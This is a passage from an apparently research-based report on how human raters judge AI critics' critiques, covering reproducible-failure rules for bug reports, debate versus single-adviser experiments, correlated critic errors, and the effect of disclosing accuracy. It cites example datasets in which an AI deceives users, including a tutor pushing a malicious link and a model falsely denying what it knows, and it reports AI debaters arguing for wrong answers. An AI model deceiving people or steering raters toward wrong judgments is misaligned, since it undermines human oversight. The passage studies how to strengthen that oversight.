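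Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Checking comments then saves time overall only if more than 30/80 of them, or 37.5%, are correct. If a failing test cuts the checking time to two minutes, the threshold falls to 22/80, or 27.5%. This is why Meta's team could tolerate so many false alarms. However, the calculation assumes that a false alarm still wastes another 20 minutes, and that figure would rise if a failing test made people more likely to believe a wrong comment.

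Trębacz and colleagues also distinguish this reviewer from the automated checks OpenAI uses in training, where catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. A critic tuned for training may therefore be a poor one to show raters.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure doesn't measure how often the comments were right, since some authors may have changed correct code to satisfy the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, mainly because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

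### Demands for proof in open-source projects

Maintainers of open-source software have had to judge many AI-written critiques in the form of vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. In early 2026, the curl project stopped paying people for finding vulnerabilities.

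Other projects began to demand proof. In *Documentation: security-bugs*, a patch to the Linux kernel's guidance on reporting security bugs, Tarreau (2026) told people who use AI to have their tool produce a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) and to test it thoroughly. If the tool can't produce a working one, he wrote, the report's validity "should be seriously questioned". Google also started asking for "higher-quality proof" in its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

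None of these accounts measures the effect of requiring proof, and curl's experience shows how easy it would be to overestimate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions had stopped being a problem by April, and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as before the AI reports began. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, apparently, replied under the name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". A project that had started requiring proof that winter might have credited the rule with an improvement that came from better AI tools.

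Better reports did not reduce the work either. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, most of them long and detailed, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). A reproducer also can't show whether a bug is a security problem. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs reported to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones that reporters misclassify because they don't know which attacks the kernel is meant to withstand.

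### Flaws without a failing test

Many flaws cause no failure that a rater can reproduce. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable. A system in which one stolen key opens every account may work exactly as specified. No program can demonstrate that an essay is badly organised. A proof may skip an essential step and still reach a true conclusion, so there is no counterexample to find.

Other flaws do cause failures, but not reliably in a sandbox. Two parts of a program may interfere only when they run at the same instant, or a fault may appear only after days of use or on a particular device. Tarreau's patch addresses part of this problem by classing a bug as "likely not a security bug" if nobody can test a fix because it depends on rare hardware. This may be sensible for overloaded maintainers, since few people use such hardware, but it treats the difficulty of testing a bug as evidence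 that the bug is harmless.

The rule can make the critiques a rater sees more accurate while hiding real flaws. In an invented example, 60 of 100 critiques describe real flaws and 40 are false alarms. The rule removes 30 of the false alarms, but also 12 critiques that describe real flaws, because the critic could not reproduce them. The share of correct critiques rises from 60% to 83%, but the rater is no longer told about a fifth of the real flaws. A developer could instead show unreproduced critiques separately, label them as unreproduced, and require quoted evidence for them. That would recover some of the real flaws but also let some of the false alarms back in.

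None of these studies compared raters who saw critiques with reproducible failures to similar raters who saw the same critiques without them. Requiring a reproducible failure should remove many of the invented bugs that critics such as CriticGPT report, but its effect on raters' accuracy is unknown. Raters could even find the remaining false alarms harder to reject, because each would come with a test that fails. A useful trial would therefore need to deliberately include both false alarms backed by faulty tests and false alarms that the sandbox would remove.

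## Showing the rater opposed critiques or several answers

When a critic can't support its claim with a failing test or a telling quotation, a developer can show the rater an opposing critique. In the Python example, the false claim about zero would appear beside a second critique pointing out that the line before the slice handles that case. The rater would still read the false claim, but the recommended score of 2 would anchor their judgment less with a different score next to it. The rater would also know that the critiques can't both be right, and which line to check.

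### Four forms of rival

A developer can instruct one model to defend the output and another to attack it. Each writes a single critique, and the rater decides which has the better case. Because the developer assigns the sides in advance, on each item one of the two models argues for the wrong side.

Two critics can also work independently, with no assigned sides, and report whatever flaws they find. The rater then has to find the reason for any disagreement and judge how much to trust any agreement.

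In a debate, the models also answer each other's arguments over several rounds, and in some versions the rater can question them. A good reply can expose a false claim that the rater would have missed, but the rater has to follow the whole exchange and avoid favoring a model just because it writes better.

The critic can also offer a list of candidate answers without recommending one. For the list function, it might suggest a 2 because of the alleged bug at zero and a 7 because the code handles every case. The rater chooses one or gives another answer. This takes less reading than a debate, but the rater may assume that the right answer is on the list.

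### Critics that share a mistake

Two independent critics help only if they make different mistakes. Similar models probably learned from much of the same text, so if one expects the familiar bug at zero, the other may expect it too.

Suppose that each critic gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" and is wrong on a share *e* of items, and that the correlation between their errors is *φ*. Then

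*P*(both wrong) = *e*² + *φ*·*e*·(1 − *e*)

The table's 20% error rate is invented. Its correlation of 0.60 comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which measured it between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, two models from different companies. The models were answering questions, not writing critiques.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
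| Both critics right | 64% | 73.6% |
| Critics disagree | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both critics wrong | 4% | 13.6% |

Two critics that agree are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 84% of the time with the correlated errors, which is barely better than one critic's 80%. A rater who sees the same false alarm twice will probably find it more convincing, although the second critique adds very little evidence.

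In the results behind that correlation, Sonnet was wrong on 33% of the held-out questions. On those questions, a second model, Gemini, was also wrong about three-quarters of the time, and a panel of three unaided people was wrong 63% of the time.

Assigning two models opposite sides guarantees a disagreement, but it doesn't give them different knowledge. If both predict that the code fails when the input is zero, the model assigned to defend the code may write about its good style and never mention the line that handles zero.

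### Debates compared with a single adviser

Experiments on debate usually ask people, called judges, to choose between two answers to a question. The standard comparison is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design.

Early results were mixed. In experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, short debates without full access to the text did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts (as summarised by Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

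*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a better result when the debaters could quote from a story that the judges could not read. With people arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. With AI models arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of their quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, which made a single AI adviser less harmful than a human one. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40% of the time. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the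 debaters more persuasive helped further.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which judges already had opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. They recorded an answer, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, whom they could question, and answered again. The AI advisers had reference sources that the judges did not see. The table combines sessions in which the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer and sessions in which it disagreed:

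| What judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser who was right | 62% | 84% |
| A single adviser who was wrong | 61% | 37% |
| All single advisers | 61% | 60% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

Overall, judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after a single adviser. Sceptical judges were right 69% and 64% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

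This comparison favours debate, because most critics are right more than half the time. If these judges had responded the same way to an adviser that was right on 80% of claims, about 75% of their final answers would have been right, five percentage points more than after a debate. The two methods would be equally accurate with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time.

The same calculation gives a higher figure, about 86%, for the human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assuming that half of the single advisers in that study were dishonest. It gives about 60% for the two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested. All three figures are rough, since judges might trust an adviser more after seeing it get most claims right. But they suggest that opposed arguments are worth showing when a critic is weak or possibly dishonest, and may lower accuracy when the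 critic is good.

### Debate without a hidden text

A rater can usually read the whole output that a critic reviews, so experiments that hide a source text from the judge are an imperfect guide. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text and relied on the models knowing more than the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged one topic.

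Judges who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who exchanged messages with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be random variation. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and a single adviser does not, but the two groups started 10 points apart. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may be a return to that level.

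Two other groups in the same experiment also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average gain across all three groups is about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than the first group's 16. After reading a debate, people were still right only 54% to 63% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

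Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk to each other. When the researchers grouped judges who had read the debate and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among judges after the debate barely changed their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Two candidate answers on hard items

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether seeing a second answer helps people where a model is unsure. They assembled 1,886 questions on subjects including general knowledge, long texts and deception by AI assistants. They then selected those on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, before giving their own. A separate group answered without assistance.

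| | No assistance | Two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The 17.4-point gain where the model was right is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong could be, because its 95% interval runs from a 2-point loss to a 13-point gain.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance because raters still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. It isn't over-reliance as defined here, because raters did no worse with the wrong advice than without it. If the true loss were 2 points, the break-even share would be only about 11%. But unassisted raters were right on only 19% of the items the model got wrong, so they had little accuracy to lose.

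The majority answers on all 191 low-confidence items also show two kinds of failure that the averages obscure. On 15 items, neither suggestion was right, and the majority answer was right without help but wrong with it. These included questions about humour, where people may have an advantage, and tedious logic puzzles, where a wrong suggestion offered a shortcut. On another 20 items, one suggestion was right but the majority answer was still wrong.

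The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. With a long text, for example, a suggestion gave raters something specific to look for. On 18 items, the majority found the right answer even though neither suggestion was correct, often because one of them was close.

Xu and colleagues also found signs that raters anchored on the first suggestion even when the second was right. An obvious remedy is to shuffle the order of the suggestions.

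### Three answers in random order

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tried that remedy on a much larger scale, with 3,957 items and 416 raters across its conditions. The raters' tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three candidate answers with short rationales. The interface showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters, with the top row calculated from the other results:

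| | No assistance | Three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (65.3% of items) | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Panels gained 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 on those it got wrong. For panels to break even, Sonnet had to be right on about 69% of questions, or 16.1 / (7.3 + 16.1). It fell just short, so panels did slightly worse overall. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, they lost over two-fifths of the correct answers that people had given.

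That loss matters most when approving a bad output is dangerous. On detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, panels were right 89.7% of the time without assistance and 81.2% with the three answers. On safe plans, they were more accurate with the three answers.

The researchers call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned participants at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without assistance, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the difference.

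"Right" and "wrong" in the table describe the answers Sonnet gave when working alone, not the list that raters saw. For one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when working alone but not when producing the candidate answers, and panels given those candidates did 26.3 points worse on this set. Without this set, the overall result would have been a gain of about one point instead of a small loss. A fifth of the items asked which reply a particular person had preferred, so a "wrong" answer there may only reflect a difference in taste.

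Randomising the order and hiding confidence did not stop raters from choosing Sonnet's favourite. When the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right answer in the deception dataset, and 16% in the dataset of preferred replies. Questions in both datasets have only two possible answers.

The rationales probably revealed which answer Sonnet favoured. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. The reference label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's rationale for "not deceptive" stated flatly that the denial was truthful, while its rationale for "deceptive" began with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw both rationales chose "not deceptive". A developer who wants a list that doesn't reveal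 the model's preference would have to make the model argue equally hard for every answer, which brings the list closer to a debate.

The list of three answers also made voting less useful. By a rough calculation from the results on the 3,163 held-out items, a single rater was right about 59% of the time without the list and 61% with it. A panel of three was right 64.6% of the time without the list and 63.3% with it. Voting therefore added nearly six points without the list and less than three with it, presumably because the list led raters to make the same mistakes. The list could improve accuracy for a developer who collects one rating per item but reduce it for one who collects three.

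Both studies also tested giving raters smaller questions instead of rival answers. A model split each task into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the others to the rater. In the larger study, which used Gemini for this, panel accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong.

Xu and colleagues found that splitting a task into smaller questions this way can leave out the question that matters. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini split the task of spotting this into ten questions about gardening. In their low-confidence test, the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception items.

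### When one side is plainly wrong

The usual objection to showing raters both sides is that it creates false balance. An attack on an obviously sound output may raise doubts that nobody would otherwise have had. A single critic that is right on 80% of items shows the rater a wrong critique on 20% of them, while two critics assigned to opposite sides show one on every item.

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough check. For judges with mainstream views, the table gives the share who abandoned a right answer and the share who corrected a wrong one:

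| What judges saw | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser who was right | 9% | 78% |
| A debate | 13% | 43% |
| A single adviser who was wrong | 61% | 9% |

Hearing the wrong side in a debate led these judges to give up few right answers. The bigger problem was that they corrected far fewer of their mistakes after a debate than after hearing from a truthful adviser alone. The researchers had selected claims whose false versions were plausible, so the study didn't test obvious cases. A developer could keep many of those cases out of debate by showing opposed critiques only when the critic disagrees with the rater's blind rating.

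A harder problem is that a debate may reward the more persuasive side. Debate's proponents argue that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues found some evidence against this claim when AI models acted as judges and discussed their answers in panels of seven, with some models instructed to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When every panel member was a copy of the same model, 16.5% of those in a correct minority gave up their answer, while 8.6% of those in a wrong minority adopted the right one.

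In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, to 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges were AIs with implanted beliefs, so the result may not apply to people. It is still a reason to use different models as critics, and to have each write its critique before reading the other's.

The rules for evidence can also apply to both sides. If the critic attacking the list function must quote the line it blames, and the defender must quote the line that handles zero, the rater can compare the two lines and ignore the rhetoric. This helps less with matters of taste, where neither side may have anything decisive to quote.

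Raters may also ignore both sides, as they may have done in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. The COVID-19 judges did change their answers in about a quarter of debates, but they could question the debaters instead of only reading finished arguments.

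## Telling raters how often the critic is wrong

Raters have to decide how far to believe each critique, which should be easier if they know how often the critic is wrong. A developer can give them a single accuracy figure for the critic, break its record down by type of flaw, or attach a confidence figure to each critique. Raters can also learn from practice items, where they find out afterwards whether the critique was right.

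### How a rational rater would use the record

Suppose a developer announces that 80% of the critic's verdicts are right. A rater who can't judge an item at all should accept the verdict. Most raters have some idea, though, and should combine it with the critic's view. To do that they need two rates behind the overall figure. Say the critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. A flag is then four times as likely on a flawed answer, so

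odds of a flaw after a flag = odds before × (0.80 / 0.20)

A rater who has read the list function and thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw starts with odds of 1 to 9. The critic's flag raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance. The rater should look again, but if they find nothing, the function is still more likely to be sound than flawed. This calculation is correct only if the critic's errors are unrelated to the rater's.

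A record of the critic's accuracy on each type of flaw gives the rater a more relevant figure than the overall average. If the critic is right in 40% of its claims about boundary cases and 90% of its claims about ordering (both figures are invented), the rater should be much more sceptical of the alleged bug at zero, which is a boundary case, than of a claim about ordering. The developer needs many checked critiques to build this record, since 200 spread evenly over ten types leave only 20 of each.

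Confidence figures give each critique its own probability of being right. If the figures are well calibrated, a rater should defer to the critic only when the rater's own judgment is less likely to be right.

Practice items give the rater a sample of the critic's judgments. If the critic is right on 16 of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a good critic from a useless one, but not 75% accuracy from 85%. Practice may also show the rater where the critic goes wrong.

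### The same critic on a different batch

A record can mislead even when the critic hasn't changed. The table applies the same two rates, 80% and 20%, to two batches of 1,000 answers:

| | 30% of answers flawed | 10% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Sound answers flagged | 140 | 180 |
| Flags that are right | 63% | 31% |
| Unflagged answers that are sound | 90% | 97% |
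| All verdicts that are right | 80% | 80% |

A rater who believes every flag would be right about most flagged answers in the first batch but wrong about roughly two-thirds of them in the second. Overall accuracy is 80% in both batches, so it does not show this difference. Such a shift is likely whenever the model under review improves, because a better model produces fewer flawed answers and a larger share of the critic's flags are therefore false alarms.

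Confidence figures have the same weakness. A critic that learned from the first batch to report 63% confidence in its flags would be badly overconfident on the second.

A developer can correct for the shift by publishing the two flag rates together with an estimate of how many answers in the current batch are flawed. The estimate doesn't require new labels. With these rates, the critic flags 20% of all answers plus another 0.6 points for every percentage point of flawed ones, so

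share flawed = (share flagged − 0.20) / 0.60

The critic flags 38% of the first batch and 26% of the second, which gives 30% and 10%. The method fails if the new answers are of a different kind and the two rates no longer apply.

### What people did with an accuracy figure

The classic experiments on disclosing a model's accuracy predate AI critics that write critiques, and their participants saw only predictions. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, the workers saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others got no figure. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through the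 40 cases, each worker saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

Before that screen, workers followed the model more often if they had read that its accuracy was high. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, compared with 1.4% once they had seen the screen. In a second experiment, the model was right on only 55% of the first 20 cases. Once people had seen this, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% made no detectable difference.

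The third experiment is directly relevant to changing batches. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of its predictions in the first half, depending on which of the 1,042 new workers was seeing them. In the second half, all the workers saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. How often they followed these predictions depended on the model's first-half record, even though it no longer applied.

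Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not whether they followed it when they should have. An overall accuracy figure can't help people much in telling right advice from wrong, because it is the same for every item. It mostly makes them more or less responsive to all advice. Explaining the figure better may not help either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the AI or how well person and AI performed together.

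### Confidence figures and known weak spots

A confidence figure varies from item to item, and people respond to it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers had 20 practice cases with feedback, then 40 real ones. In each, they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half had to choose without seeing the model's prediction. Half of all the workers were shown the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

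When workers were shown the model's confidence, they chose its prediction much more often if that confidence was above 80%. When they weren't shown it, they chose the prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Practice and feedback after every case had apparently not taught them which cases were difficult for the model.

Yet the confidence figure did not make the workers' final answers detectably more accurate. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was also more accurate at every level of its confidence, so following it every time would have beaten any rule that used its confidence to decide when to follow it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures would be more useful where people have knowledge the model lacks. They had nine people in each of eight groups, so they could also have missed a modest benefit.

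Later results are no more encouraging. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that people's willingness to follow a model was generally influenced more by its stated and observed accuracy than by its confidence. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, fairly well calibrated confidence figures did not prevent over-reliance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which overstating a model's confidence could make people more accurate. That makes sense when people under-rely on a good model, but overstating the confidence of a critic that raises many false alarms would be dangerous.

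Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested telling people which types of item an AI often gets wrong. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and warnings about the AI's weak spots, such as that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time. Each person saw 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five from one weak type and 20% of the five from another.

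In the bird and review tasks, people who had the AI with warnings were more accurate than people working alone, but not reliably more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings. The satellite task showed no overall difference. The warnings helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not.

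In the fake-review task, the warnings made no detectable difference on the reviews that carried them. Participants could read that the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either real or fake, they could have reversed the AI's answer on each of these and been right on 80%. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override an AI they knew was probably wrong. A similar warning on a critique would probably work better if it also named a check, such as running the function with *n* set to zero.

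### Three right or wrong suggestions at the start

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and included no critique or explanation.

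The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored everyone on the other seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted wrong figures. This result may differ from that of the speed-dating experiments because participants there saw the model's score on a screen. Beck and colleagues describe no such feedback, so anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to think badly of the AI.

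Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy did not fall, although the paper presents the effect mainly as a harm. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, people became more willing to accept the AI's figures but no worse at telling good ones from bad. A developer who requires a written reason only from raters who reject a critique could bias them toward acceptance in the same way. It would be better to ask for a reason whether they accept or reject it.

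The kind of error mattered far more than any of these changes to the task. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure on one table where seeing why it was correct took the same sort of knowledge, which raters can't get from being told how often the critic errs.

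A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, and Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. This is a weak reason to recruit raters who dislike AI, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. Sceptical participants also rejected more correct figures, and with a critic that is right nine times in ten, that habit could cause more errors than it prevents.

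No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

### Warnings, lessons and payments

A general warning that the critic makes mistakes doesn't require a record of its past errors, but it gives the rater no reason to doubt one critique more than another. The raters who checked EduPanel's scores had such a warning and still caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

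Short lessons on how AI systems fail have a mixed record. Puppart and Aru reported in 2025 that one such lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Both results may be correct, because a student can use a model more thoughtfully and still fail to recognise a particular wrong answer.

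Paying for accuracy has better support, although the evidence comes from an extreme case. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people across five experiments answered questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's short answers were nearly always wrong. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for some participants. Some also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

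| | No AI advice | Wrong AI advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, unpaid | 27% | 7% |
| Right answers, paid | 27% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, unpaid | 35% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, paid | 39% | 7% |

Payment recovered about a third of the accuracy that people lost because of the advice. Everyone saw the advice, so the gain presumably came from overriding it more often. In two earlier experiments, people had to request the advice, and those with money at stake requested it less. The advice was almost never right, so these experiments don't measure how much good advice people would reject under the same payments.

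The bonuses in the speed-dating and emissions experiments had no detectable effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also fined people for wrong answers and let them decline at no cost, which may explain the difference. Their questions may also explain it, since participants could often do better by ignoring the AI altogether.

When an answer was on the screen, almost nobody said they were unsure and declined to answer. This is a reason for concern for any developer who expects raters to pass uncertain items to an expert. In one experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 when they could consult it.

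To pay raters for accuracy, a developer also needs reference labels. Paying them for agreeing with each other instead rewards following the critic if they all read the same critique.

### Planted errors in the working queue

Mixing test items into raters' ordinary work would supply some of those labels and could also keep the critic's record up to date. Experts would first check a random sample of the critic's real critiques from the current batch to measure how often each type of claim is wrong. The developer would then plant errors of the same types in the queue. After a rater scores a planted item, the interface would reveal the error and show how many planted errors the rater has caught, next to the critic's error rates from the expert sample. The developer chooses the share of planted errors, so that share doesn't measure how often the critic is wrong.

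Beck and colleagues suggest that future research try something similar, placing manipulated items throughout the task and adapting the workflow to whether people detect them. None of the experiments here tested this on raters with a real critic.

A rater who has seen the critic do well for a month may go on trusting it after the answers or the critic change, just as the speed-dating participants applied an old record to new cases. Starting a new tally with each batch might help. Early mistakes can also leave raters with a lasting distrust of the critic. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people turned away from algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall.

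A critic's error rate is harder to learn when errors are rare. If 2% of its critiques are wrong, a rater who handles 50 has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. Experts who check 50 critiques and find nothing wrong still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. They would need to check about 750 to measure a 2% rate to within one percentage point.

If the developer plants errors at the critic's real error rate, raters see too few to stay alert, but if it plants many more, raters may become suspicious of correct critiques. Among 1,000 real critiques, 980 are right and 20 are wrong, so if raters reject an extra 1% of the correct ones, they lose about ten. To make up for that, they would have to catch ten more of the 20 mistakes.

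Breaking down the critic's record by type of flaw could still help if its mistakes cluster, for example in claims about boundary cases. If they are scattered, the rater knows that about one critique in 50 is wrong but can't tell from the record which one.

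## What the protocols cost in rater time

A developer who adopts one of these protocols pays for it in rater time, which could instead buy a second person's opinion. The average time for one finished label is

time per label = *R* + *C* + *K* + *s*·*R₂*

where *R* is the time to read and score the output, *C* the time to read the critique and *K* the time to check its claims. The last term covers disputes: *s* is the share of items that go to another rater, who spends *R₂* on each.

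| Protocol | Raises | Can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rating first | *R*, because the rater writes a reason and later reopens the item | *K*, if the reason already answers the critique |
| Separate votes | *s* | *C* and *K*, to zero |
| Quoted evidence | *C*, slightly | *K* |
| Reproducible failure | Computing time | *C* and *K*, because the rater sees fewer claims |
| Two opposed critiques | *C* and *K* | Nothing |
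| Published error rates | Time outside the formula, for experts who measure the rates | *K*, on claims the critic usually gets right |

Checking the roughly 750 critiques needed to measure a 2% error rate would take an expert 25 hours at two minutes each.

The terms also affect one another. A rater who sees the critique first may read only the lines it mentions. This shortens *R*, but the rater can then miss flaws elsewhere, so a faster rating is not always better.

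### Two reading orders in radiology

For about two decades, radiologists have timed two ways of using computer aids that mark suspicious spots on an image, usually without a written argument. In concurrent reading, the marks appear with the image. In second reading, the radiologist finishes an unaided reading before seeing the marks, as in a blind-then-revise procedure.

Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021), in *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, reviewed 38 experiments on chest images. In one of them, four radiologists looked for lung nodules in 50 CT scans, first with concurrent marks and then, about 14 weeks later, with second reading:

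| | Time per scan | Share of nodules over 4 mm found |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 294 seconds | 68% |
| Marks from the start | 274 seconds | 68% |
| Marks after an unaided reading | 337 seconds | 75% |

Li and colleagues attribute these results to the wrong reading orders, so the table follows the experiment's own abstract. Reviewing the marks after finishing a reading added 43 seconds, or 15%, and raised the share of nodules found by seven percentage points. When radiologists had the marks from the start, they worked slightly faster but found no more of these nodules than they did unaided. Some of the advantage of reviewing the marks afterward may come from practice, since everyone used that order last.

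Other sources report effects in the same direction. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review of lung-nodule studies, found that concurrent reading shortened reporting time and second reading lengthened it. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules found, was about two percentage points higher with second reading, but only two studies compared the two reading orders. AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* describes the same trade-off in research from Verona. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, calls the evidence limited and its results varied.

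Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, which matter more here. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. Inexperienced readers saved the most time, 64 seconds per scan, and found every aneurysm, up from 69% without AI. But the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be chance in a study of this size.

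Marks made by people can have similar effects. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists who saw radiographers' marks read faster and mostly found more nodules, but also reported more that weren't there. The reduction in reading time doesn't account for the radiographers' time.

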